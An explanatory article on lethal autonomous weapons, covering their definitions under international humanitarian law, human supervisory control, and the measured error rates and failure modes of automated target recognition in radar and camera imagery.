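# Human supervisory control of lethal autonomous weapons and the limits of automated target recognition

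## What do "human supervisory control" and "automated target recognition" mean?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some of these weapons are as simple as a landmine. Others depend on automated target recognition (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "ship" or "vehicle". In human supervisory control, a person directs and monitors an automated process and can intervene in it. Armed forces that use autonomous weapons usually keep a supervisor who can call off an attack. ATR comes from radar and image processing, while supervisory control comes from research on the people who run power stations and fly aircraft. Weapons combine the two because the supervisor is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

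### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes weapons that "select and engage" ("apply force to") targets without human intervention. A person switches the weapon on, but sensor readings of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals then trigger the strike. The user therefore does not choose the specific person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, and probably will not know in advance.

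The definition does not depend on how sophisticated a weapon is or whether it uses artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes mines, the rapid-fire guns that warships use against incoming missiles, similar systems that protect armoured vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive on a target.

Several things that people often call autonomous weapons fall outside the definition. A remotely piloted drone may be thousands of kilometres from its pilot, but the pilot decides on every shot. A missile locked on to a target that a person chose uses automation only to follow that target. A missile that its crew sends into an area to find its own target does meet the definition. A decision-support system recommends targets to people but does not itself apply force. This last distinction can be blurred in practice, because a decision-support system can run the same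 recognition software as a weapon, and a person who approves its suggestions without checking them has given up much of the choice.

Richard Moyes explained the underlying difference in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons development. With a traditional gun or bomb, a commander chooses "where and when" to apply force, based on a belief that the target will be there at that time. With a mine or a missile-defence gun, people choose a "what", meaning a kind of thing, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when force is applied.

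Not every government accepts such a broad definition. Germany proposed one covering only systems that can reason about a changing situation without a set of pre-defined goals, which excludes the mine and the ship's gun. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. Because definitions differ, one writer may say that armies have used autonomous weapons for decades and another that nobody has fielded one yet, even if they agree on every fact.

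### Target profiles and recognition software

Every weapon that meets the ICRC's definition needs a target profile, the set of sensor conditions under which it will apply force. In Article 36's example, an anti-vehicle mine explodes when something presses on it with more than about 150 kilograms. The people who laid it intended to hit enemy vehicles, but the condition they specified was weight, which a loaded bus meets as well as a tank does. An anti-personnel mine with a threshold of 10 kilograms has a much wider profile, and a small child is heavy enough to set it off.

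So we always have to distinguish what the user means to hit from what fits the profile. A narrower profile matches fewer bystanders but misses real targets whose readings fall just outside it. With a cruder profile, the weapon misses fewer targets but strikes more things that nobody meant to attack, so users must keep those things away by other means, such as fencing off a minefield.

A mine has a target profile but no recognition software. Cameras and radars produce much richer data than a pressure plate, and ATR has to turn that data into a statement such as "this is a warship" before a target profile can use it. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds up a picture of the ground as the aircraft or satellite carrying it moves along. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in this type of radar, splits the task into two stages. Detection searches a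 large image for regions that may contain a target. Classification then assigns each region to a category, such as "oil tanker". The software works from the object's signature, which is the pattern the object produces in that particular sensor. It has to separate the object from clutter, which is everything in view that is not a target but may resemble one.

How informative the resulting label is depends on the classes the designers chose. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on military scenes, viewed from the air and from the ground, using two classes, "person" and "vehicle". Cars and buses were in the same class as tanks and military trucks, so a model could get a perfect score without distinguishing a bus from a tank. The researchers merged these categories so they could evaluate models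 trained on civilian images. Other systems use much finer classes.

### Where supervisory control comes from

The idea of supervisory control is about sixty years old and began with robot arms. An operator on Earth who steers a machine in space has to wait for each signal to travel out and back, so controlling every movement by hand is slow and clumsy. *Supervisory control of manipulation* (Ferrell and Sheridan, 1967) describes work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on designs for remote manipulators in which a person sets the goal and the machine handles the detailed movements.

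By the 1980s computers had put many other operators in the same position, and the US National Research Council gathered nine specialists for a workshop on the subject. Their report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traces the name to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The report applies the term to aircraft, ships, oil and chemical plants, power stations and factory robots. Its simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic door. More generally, the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from what happened, then repeats the cycle.

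Two observations in that report apply directly to weapons. The first is that a supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with the information available. The second is a reason to keep the supervisor anyway. Sheridan and Hennessy record a common belief at the time that people did far better than computers in non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could write down, as criteria and equations, what a good outcome would be. They were thinking of industrial processes, and computers have changed enormously since 1984, but the argument depends on whether anyone can specify the right answer beforehand, not on computing speed.

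### Sharkey's thesis of 2014

Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, brought this research to the debate on weapons. In March 2014 the ICRC invited representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts to a meeting in Geneva. The published record, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), includes Sharkey's contribution, "Autonomous weapons and human supervisory control". Sharkey proposed that governments rank weapons by how much control a person keeps rather than by how autonomous the weapons are, on a five-level scale from careful deliberation about each target to no human involvement. A later chapter, Sharkey (2016), *Staying in the loop*, developed the argument using the psychology of human decisions. The aim was to divide the work between computers, which search large data sets and respond quickly, and people, who are better at deliberating, applying varied experience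 to new situations and making judgements.

Sharkey measured autonomous weapons against international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Three of its rules matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
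- **Precaution:** attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid or minimise harm to them, which includes checking the target beforehand and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

From these Sharkey derived six minimum requirements. To comply with the law, a fully autonomous weapon would have to be able to:

1. tell military people and objects from non-military ones;
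2. determine whether a target is legitimate;
3. make decisions about proportionality;
4. adapt when circumstances change;
5. handle unexpected moves by an enemy who is adapting too;
6. deal with other autonomous systems whose combat software it knows nothing about.

Sharkey told the meeting that computing was unlikely to meet all six within the foreseeable future. After decades of research, ATR worked only on military objects in scenes with little clutter, such as tanks in the desert or ships at sea. It was unreliable in more cluttered scenes, and armed forces did not use it there. It was considerably harder to tell combatants from civilians or from people who are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture, and so protected from attack). Sharkey expected sensors and image processing to improve in the longer term, but said that methods for determining the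 legitimacy of a target were "not even in the pipeline yet".

We should test that thesis against what has happened since, and its two claims could fare differently. The claim about clutter concerns performance, so better software could overturn it. The claim about legitimacy is that there is no method for determining whether attacking a particular person or object at a particular moment is lawful and justified. Software could identify every object in a scene correctly and still be unable to determine this. Sharkey's three-page summary gives no error rates or test results for either claim, so in 2014 both rested on expert judgement. That judgement was well informed, but settling the claim about clutter requires measurements.

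A more basic objection to the list of requirements is that it requires the machine to do what the law requires of people. In the ICRC's reading, human commanders must determine whether an attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they must do so before switching it on, for every strike it could make anywhere in its area of operation while it is active. If that is right, a weapon that fails most of the six requirements might still be lawful where they hardly arise, such as a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty stretch of sea, where there are no civilians to consider. Some participants at the 2014 meeting argued along these lines, and others answered that it would be difficult to keep the weapons within such limits. Sharkey left some room for this view in a footnote that sets aside automatic defences against shells and missiles, such as the Phalanx gun, as "not fully autonomous"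 and possibly acceptable against military objects, with a warning about expanding their role. The six requirements are therefore best read as what a weapon would need if nobody had first narrowed its task and surroundings.

The sharpest disagreement at the meeting came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and the wish for revenge, while a robot that has no need to protect itself can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. He thought such machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, and saw a possible moral duty to use them if so. Yet in his summary he also listed target discrimination and the recognition of people who are hors de combat among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve, and expected success "not soon and not easily". The two men largely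 agreed about the state of the technology in 2014, but disagreed about where it was heading and whether human soldiers set a standard worth keeping.

### How armed forces use these weapons now

Present practice is much narrower than the definition allows. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against incoming missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and human operators watch almost all of them in real time and can intervene. The ICRC gives no counts to support "most" and "almost all", though its 2014 report described much the same practice. The main exception is mines, which armies have used with far fewer restrictions. Their terrible effects on civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

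These habits keep the weapons in roughly the conditions where Sharkey thought recognition could work: distinctive military objects, little clutter and a person watching. Most are habits rather than requirements, though, and the ICRC sees them loosening. It says armed forces are bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, and widening both the kinds of target and the situations of use. Its main example of a move from defence to attack is loitering munitions. The ICRC is campaigning for a treaty to limit these weapons, so it has a reason to stress the trend, but the Pentagon's own announcements support its account. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on September 30, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

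In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, without publishing the new text. Bloomberg's reporters read it, and NDTV carried their account in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current practice, but that in future systems "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the doctrine's new chapter is about the future. But a person who monitors actions a machine has started is a supervisor in the 1984 sense, with the limits on awareness that Sheridan and Hennessy described.

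## How does recognition software decide that something is a target, and how often is it wrong?

Recognition software reports a target when a score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more real targets, so the mistakes a supervisor has to catch depend partly on where the threshold is set. The detection probability is the share of real targets that the software reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. Users most want to know what share of reports are right, which depends on both rates and on how many targets there are to find.

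### The three stages of 1993

In 1993 Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a design for recognising targets in radar images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* treats this design as the start of complete recognition systems for such images. The design was part of a US programme for weapons that could find mobile targets such as Scud missile launchers. Novak, Owirka and Netishen describe its three stages in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*. Each stage passes on fewer candidates than it receives.

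In pre-screening, the software searches the whole image for bright spots. It compares each small patch of ground with its surroundings and keeps the patches that stand out. To save computing time, it works at a resolution of one metre, although the radar can resolve details of about 30 centimetres.

Discrimination cuts out a square about 37 metres wide around each bright spot and examines it at full resolution, in order to discard natural clutter such as trees. The software slides and turns a vehicle-sized rectangle until it contains as much of the reflected energy as possible. It then measures texture in three ways:

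- how much the brightness varies inside the rectangle;
- how much of the energy comes from the brightest 5% of points, which is a large share for vehicles and a smaller one for vegetation;
- whether the brightest points lie singly or bunch together, on a scale where isolated points score 0, a line scores 1 and a filled area scores 2.

On the last measure, a tree in one of the laboratory's images scored 0.29 and the roof of a house scored 1.25. The measure separates trees from man-made objects but not houses from tanks, and most buildings and bridges pass this stage.

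The software therefore has to reject the buildings as well as classify the vehicles. It compares each remaining object with stored reference images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, with 72 images of each taken from different directions. It then labels the object according to the best match, or as clutter if no match reaches a minimum score.

Novak and colleagues ran the system on five square kilometres of ground without targets and on 339 images of targets. Pre-screening left about 30 false alarms per square kilometre, discrimination cut that to 3, and classification to 0.3. The system found every uncamouflaged vehicle, but the team had trained it on those same images and set the thresholds so that it would miss none of them. Its performance on 162 images of vehicles under radar camouflage is a better test. Pre-screening found 82% of these, 75% remained after discrimination,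 and 70% remained after classification. Losses accumulate because later stages cannot recover a target that an earlier one dropped.

The last stage correctly labelled 85% of the camouflaged vehicles that reached it, so the whole system found and correctly identified about 60% of all camouflaged vehicles. It labelled 13% of the howitzers that reached it as personnel carriers, along with 14% of the clutter. The final false alarm rate of 0.3 per square kilometre is also less reliable than it looks, because it represents only one or two objects in five square kilometres.

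### What learned networks replaced and what they kept

Engineers designed the three texture measures by hand. From the 2010s, researchers increasingly used neural networks that learn their own measures from labelled images. These networks replaced both the texture tests and the library of averaged reference pictures. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* distinguishes one-stage networks, which locate and label objects in a single pass, from two-stage networks, which first propose regions and then classify them, much as the 1993 system did.

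Learned systems keep much of the old design. The survey describes networks that use the output of a classical bright-spot detector as a map of where to look, and another network, CFARnet, that has a constant false alarm rate built in. Learned systems still depend on stored examples, though these now shape the network's internal settings during training instead of sitting in a library. They also still produce a score for each candidate, which somebody has to compare with a threshold.

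### The false alarm threshold

A fixed brightness threshold works badly, because a level that suits calm water would set off false alarms all over a rough sea. The constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which dates from 1968, adjusts the threshold to the local background. It tests the image one cell at a time. For each cell, it averages the brightness of a surrounding ring of reference cells, leaving a gap between the cell and the ring so that a large target does not spill into the average. It reports a detection if the tested cell's brightness exceeds a set multiple of that average.

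The multiple depends on how clutter behaves. In the simplest model, exponential clutter, the chance that a clutter cell exceeds t times the true average is e^(−t). With the true average in hand, the right multiple for a false alarm rate P would be ln(1/P), or about 9.2 for P = 0.0001. But the detector only has an estimate from N reference cells, and when the estimate comes out too low, more clutter crosses the threshold. Allowing for every estimate that N cells might give, the false alarm rate for a multiple α is (1 + α/N)^(−N). Setting this equal to P and solving gives the formula in El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues (2018), in *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*:

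α = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

The average brightness of the clutter cancels out, so the false alarm rate stays constant as the background gets brighter or darker.

A higher threshold also rejects real targets. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, gives the detection probability for a target whose brightness fluctuates in the same way as the clutter. If the target's average strength is S times the clutter's, the detector finds it with probability (1 + α/(N(1 + S)))^(−N). With 16 reference cells and a target 20 times as strong as the clutter, the two formulas give:

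| False alarm rate per cell | Threshold, as a multiple of average clutter | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.34 | 78% |
| 0.0001 | 12.45 | 56% |
| 0.000001 | 21.94 | 36% |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold, from the second row to the third, means the software misses 20 more targets in every hundred. The loss is smaller for stronger targets. When the target is 100 times as strong as the clutter, the same change lowers detection from 88% to 81%.

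More reference cells would lower the multiple. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) uses the same formula with 56 cells, which would bring the multiple for P = 0.0001 down to about 10.0. But a wider ring is more likely to include a different kind of ground, and the formula holds only if the clutter is uniform and there is no second target in the ring. El-Darymli and colleagues note that many real scenes break both assumptions. Weinberg simulated a boundary between weak and strong clutter with a detector set to a false alarm rate of 0.0001. While the tested cell was on the weak side, strong clutter in the ring raised the threshold, and the false alarm rate fell below 0.0001. Once the tested cell was in strong clutter, with weaker clutter still in part of the ring, the rate jumped above 0.0001. The false alarm rate is therefore least stable at the edges of woods,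 towns and harbours. A strong second target in the ring also raises the threshold and can hide the first.

Readers need to know what unit a quoted false alarm rate uses. A square kilometre contains a million one-metre cells, so a rate of 0.0001 per cell means about 100 false alarms per square kilometre. Lincoln Laboratory counted false alarms per square kilometre, while other testers count them per vehicle. Readers also need to know what a detection means, because many CFAR detectors model only the background and contain no description of a target. Their detections show only that something is unlike its surroundings.

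### When most reports are wrong

In theory, a detector could do better by weighing the evidence in each cell against how common targets are. Designers usually do not try this because, as El-Darymli and colleagues explain, nobody knows in practice how common targets are. Designers instead set a fixed false alarm rate and accept whatever detection probability results. The share of reports that are correct still depends on how common targets are.

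Suppose a detector finds 95% of missile launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. In a region with 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, it correctly reports 19 launchers but also reports about 100 of the other 9,980 vehicles. Only 19 of its roughly 119 reports are right. At a military depot with 40 vehicles, 20 of them launchers, the same detector again correctly reports 19 launchers, but on average it reports only 0.2 other vehicles.

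| Scene | False alarm rate | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 1% | 19 | about 100 | 16% |
| 20 launchers among 40 vehicles | 1% | 19 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles | 0.01% | 19 | about 1 | 95% |

If a share b of the vehicles are targets, the detection probability is D and the false alarm rate is F, then the share of reports that are correct is Db / (Db + F(1 − b)). When targets are rare enough, false alarms outnumber correct reports. This helps explain why armed forces have had fewer problems with guns that shoot at incoming missiles over open sea, where few other things fly fast towards a ship.

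The last row of the table shows the false-alarm rate needed for 95% of reports in the large region to be right. The detector could raise only one false alarm among 9,980 vehicles, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the earlier rate. The row optimistically assumes that the detector would still find 95% of launchers. If the designers lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, the detector will miss more launchers, as in the radar example, though how many more depends on the detector.

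Proving such a low rate is also hard. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, testers would have to run the software on about 30,000 non-targets without a single false alarm. Those non-targets would need to be typical of the region and independent of one another, so 30,000 frames of the same few lorries would not be enough. Two decades of better networks have not reduced the number needed, and openly described military test sets are much smaller. The one in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* has 5,269 marked vehicles, military and civilian together, in frames from 80 videos.

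### Objects that are not on the list

The launcher example treats all other vehicles alike, but some resemble launchers more than others, and some belong to types the designers never included. Most neural classifiers handle these unfamiliar types badly because they must assign every object to one of the classes they were trained on.

The trouble comes from the last step of the calculation, called softmax. The network produces a raw score for each class, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. These percentages depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize tanks, personnel carriers and howitzers. Raw scores of 9, 6 and 6 give 91% for "tank" and 4.5% for each of the others. Raw scores of −3, −6 and −6, which could mean that the object is a poor match for all three classes, give the same percentages. The classifier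 can therefore label a combine harvester a tank with 91% confidence because it looks slightly more like a tank than like the other two.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by writing the classifier's output as the probability of a class given the image and given that the object belongs to one of the known classes. That probability does not apply to an object that belongs to none of them. The 1993 design was better than a plain softmax classifier here because its minimum match score let it reject an object that resembled nothing in the library. However, it still accepted 14% of the clutter and rejected 16% of the howitzers.

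Open-set recognition is the task of naming known objects while rejecting unknown ones. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a common method has been to set a threshold on the classifier's probability, on the assumption that unknown objects receive low probabilities. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Known Meets Unknown* that this assumption fails when an unknown object resembles a known class, because the network's internal descriptions of the two overlap and the unknown object also gets high confidence. For a weapon, such an object might be a civilian lorry with the same chassis as a military one.

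The most direct recent test on radar images uses civilian ships. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini et al., 2026) used two collections of images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The researchers removed one type from the training data, trained classifiers on the other two, and checked whether low confidence picked out the type the classifiers had never seen. They scored the results on a scale where 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than chance. Removing each type in turn from each collection gave six cases, and they tried six pretrained networks on each. Even the best network for each case scored between 42% and 75%. In three cases it scored below 50%, which means it tended to be more confident about the unknown ships than about the known ones.

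Other scores did better. One measures the distance between the network's internal description of an image and the average description of each known class. It reached 88% for tankers in one collection but only 48% in the other. Awais and colleagues retrained only a small final part of each network, so full training might improve these figures. Still, the difference for tankers shows that a rejection method that works on one set of images may fail on another.

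Filling in the library does not remove the problem and can worsen it for whatever is still missing. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types and tested it from a steeper or shallower angle. When the training and test angles differed by 45 degrees and the network had trained on no images from the test angle, it identified 22.4% of vehicles correctly. When Shaya added training images from the test angle for most types but not for a few, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%. The network assigned most of their images to the types it had seen from that angle. An army with excellent data on some vehicles and poor data on others should expect the same kind of mistake.

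### What a confidence score means

A confidence score of 90% has a clear meaning only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the objects it labels with that confidence are what the label says. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that we can test this only over the long run, by comparing many predictions with what turned out to be true. Because calibration is a property of a large group of predictions, it does not guarantee anything about the one vehicle on the screen, which may be of a type that the classifier nearly always gets wrong.

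A confidence score also depends on where it was measured. Suppose the makers of the launcher detector calibrated it at the depot, where half the vehicles were launchers and 99% of its reports were right. They could honestly attach a confidence of 99% to each report. In the large region, the detector would still attach 99% to its reports even though only 16% of them would be right, and this could happen without any fault in the software. A user who knows how common launchers are in the new place can correct the score, but usually nobody has that number.

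Calibration errors caused by new conditions can be harder to correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites experiments in which several popular methods of estimating uncertainty became much worse calibrated when the data changed, so a single test may overstate how well calibrated a method is. These were general image-recognition methods, not military ones, but there is no obvious reason to expect a weapon's classifier to do better. Conformal prediction, a more careful approach, gives a set of possible labels, such as "tank or personnel carrier", large enough to include the right one at a stated frequency. That frequency is mathematically guaranteed only if new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, and in war the enemy has a strong incentive to make them differ.

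A high score means that the classifier scored one class well above the others on its list. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) likewise distinguishes confidence in a class from sufficient evidence for accepting it. An operator who reads "launcher, 99%" as "a 99% chance that this is a launcher" is making an assumption about the surroundings that the software never checked.

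### From a benchmark to one place on one day

Developers usually report a single score averaged over a large set of test images, which can be accurate and still mislead. In another of their tests, Awais and colleagues trained a classifier on one collection of ships and tried it on the other. It labelled nearly every ship as a cargo ship and recognised none of the tankers or fishing vessels, yet it scored 64.5%. Cargo ships made up 64.5% of the test images, so a program that always answered "cargo ship" would have done equally well.

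An average can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* measured average precision, which combines the share of reports that are right across many thresholds. A weapon in use has only one threshold, so even a good average precision doesn't establish its actual error rates. The best model scored nearly 30%, both from the air and from the ground. Retraining the models on civilian drone footage improved them on views from the air but made them worse on views from the ground. Four-fifths of the test frames came from the ground, so the overall score fell, and someone using that score to choose software for a drone would have picked the original version, which was worse from the air.

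Radar specialists describe the gap between the laboratory and the field in terms of "extended operating conditions", which are test conditions that differ from the training data. Examples include a different viewing angle, a tank with its turret turned, a lorry half under trees and a radar with coarser resolution. In an early case at Lincoln Laboratory, detection fell from 100% for the vehicles in the training data to 70% for camouflaged vehicles. The drop can be far larger. Shaya's network was 96.8% accurate on the kinds of terrain it had trained on and 22.8% accurate on new ones.

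Conditions like these affect a whole area at once, so mistakes come in clusters. If the launcher detector's false alarm rate of 1% is an average over ten regions, it could be 0.1% in nine of them and 9.1% in the tenth, where farmers drive a lorry that looks like a launcher. With 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles in each region, about two-thirds of the detector's reports would be right in the first nine. In the tenth, it would report some 900 lorries as launchers, and 2% of its reports would be right. Looking again would not help much, because the same lorry is likely to cause the same mistake each time. Users would have to test the software in their own region, on the vehicles people drive there, to learn which kind of region it is, and repeat the test when the traffic, the season or the enemy's habits change.

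## What can an object's shape establish?

Software can identify an object's type from an image if it has trained on similar objects in similar conditions. It cannot tell from the object's shape who owns it or what they use it for, and it will mistake a good enough copy for the real thing. Recognition software works mainly on camera pictures and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The most detailed tests below use radar, while the drones that investigators have examined in Ukraine use cameras, so the test percentages do not apply directly to those drones.

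### What cameras and radars record

A camera records the light that an object reflects. The picture preserves outline, colour and markings, and it changes gradually with viewpoint, so a lorry still looks like the same lorry when the camera moves a few degrees around it. Darkness, fog, smoke and leaves can hide the object.

A radar sends out radio pulses and records their echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, and at some wavelengths through vegetation too. Metal returns strong echoes, which helps vehicles stand out, but the picture looks little like a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* describes how echoes reinforce or cancel one another, which covers the picture in grain (speckle), and how tall objects seem to lean towards the radar and cast shadows that no pulse reaches. A supervisor who could check a label on a camera picture at a glance would find this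 much harder on a radar picture.

Radar pictures are also far more sensitive to angle. Most of a vehicle's echo comes from a few flat panels and corners. A flat metal panel reflects radio waves like a mirror, so it returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost squarely. In the simplest textbook model, the echo from a panel of length L first drops to zero when the panel has turned by about λ/(2L) radians, where λ is the wavelength. At 9.6 gigahertz, a common frequency for this kind of radar, the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres, so the echo from a two-metre panel vanishes when the panel has turned by less than half a degree.

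The radar collects echoes over an arc of several degrees as it flies past. A panel that squarely faces some point on that arc appears as a bright streak. If the vehicle were turned a few degrees, that streak might disappear and a different panel might produce one instead. Pulses also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the same vehicle looks different on gravel and on grass.

### The test that everyone passes

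For thirty years, researchers have tested recognition in radar images mostly on one dataset, MSTAR. It dates from 1995 and holds 14,557 images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of all studies in the field still rely on it.

The usual test is easy because the training and test images show the same ten types of vehicle, from nearly every compass direction and at almost the same downward angle. As *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the software trains on 3,671 images that the radar took looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal. Researchers then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees.

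*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists scores of 90% for a method from 2001, over 99% for a neural network in 2016, and 99.95% for another in 2025, which would mean one or two mistakes on 3,203 images. It warns that such scores often reflect tuning to this collection. Every vehicle sits in the centre of its image on open grass, and most of the public images come from a single location. Liu and colleagues point out that the background is correlated with the vehicle type, so a network can get part of its score by recognising the ground.

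### New ground and new angles

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR, a collection of 194,324 radar images, to replace MSTAR. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini-cars to special-purpose lorries. The vehicles stood in a city, at a factory site, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. The team tried ten classification methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the best result from any method in each case.

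| What changed between training and test | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Height of view: trained at 15°, tested at 30°, 45° and 60° | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Scene: trained on sandstone and bare soil, tested in city, factory and woodland | 19,584 | 33.6% |
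| Direction of view: trained on one 60° sector, tested on the rest | 18,636 | 29.0% |

Having fewer images to train on explains part of the drop to 43.1%, but it cannot explain most of it, because networks trained on 24,361 images reached 84.6% accuracy when only the polarisation changed. Accuracy also fell as the view grew steeper. The network that did best overall when the height changed identified 63.2% of vehicles at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees.

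A high score in familiar conditions did not predict a high score elsewhere. The network that scored 96.4% in the first row had been trained earlier on a large stock of radar images. It scored 19.5% in new scenes and 2.7% in woodland, barely above the 2.5% expected from random guessing among 40 types. The network that scored highest in new scenes ranked only fifth in familiar ones. Methods that also had to locate the vehicle did worse in new scenes too, where their best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 on a different scale that combines locating and identifying.

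The test may be harder than a weapon's task because its 40 vehicle types include some that look almost the same, such as two makes of mini-car. Software that only had to tell a car from a lorry would make fewer mistakes. The test was easier in other ways, since the team parked the vehicles well apart, left out crowded car parks, and flew without rain and mostly in light wind, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

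The results show that software can now tell 40 types of vehicle apart in streets, factories and woods if it has trained in the same places. Sharkey's 2014 statement that recognition worked only in scenes with little clutter, such as tanks in the desert or ships at sea, therefore no longer holds as a general rule. The 96.4% score probably overstates the software's accuracy, because the radar recorded four polarisations and the researchers divided the images at random, so most test images would have a near-identical partner in the training set. Even so, a score that high in a city would have surprised people at the 2014 meeting.

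Networks still do poorly on unfamiliar ground. Those trained on sandstone and bare soil, which is close to Sharkey's desert, were right at most a third of the time among buildings and trees. An army can collect images on its own bases and on land it controls, but it will usually have fewer from the places where it expects to fight, and fewer still of the enemy's vehicles there.

### Training on simulated images

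Simulation is the obvious way to fill those gaps. Covering ten vehicles at every half degree of the compass and from three heights takes 21,600 images, and more are needed to include turned turrets, open doors, missing fuel tanks and different ground. Collecting real images of every combination is impossible, and for some enemy vehicles there may be no real images at all.

Camus, Houssay and colleagues used two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. One searches a three-dimensional model for the panels and corners that dominate the echo and calculates the contribution of each. The other follows rays as they bounce around the model. The team took one ready-made model per vehicle type from the internet and did not adjust it to match the vehicles in the test. Software trained only on the simulated images correctly identified almost 88% of the real MSTAR images.

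In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) reached 86% accuracy with the ray simulator alone. Leaving out the variety of real ground surfaces could lower accuracy by more than four percentage points. When they simulated each view on 30 different surfaces, 648,000 images in all, accuracy rose to 87%. A single consumer graphics card produced the images in under four hours, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

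These are good results for software trained without real radar images, but it still makes about one mistake in eight on a test where software trained on real images makes almost none. Both papers also test on MSTAR's images of vehicles on open grass, so their results do not establish how well such software would work in a city. Another team had earlier trained software on simulated images and scored almost 95% on real ones, but its simulations drew on detailed knowledge of the actual vehicles in the test, down to the side skirts and fuel tanks. An army is unlikely to know an enemy's vehicles that well. When Camus and several co-workers made the conditions slightly less favourable, the score fell to 66%.

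### Camouflage, decoys and altered images

All of these tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the software. Camouflage makes a real target fail to match, as it often did in Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 tests, while a decoy makes a worthless object match. Better recognition helps against a crude decoy but not against one that reproduces the shape and echoes of a tank, because "tank" is then the label that best fits the image.

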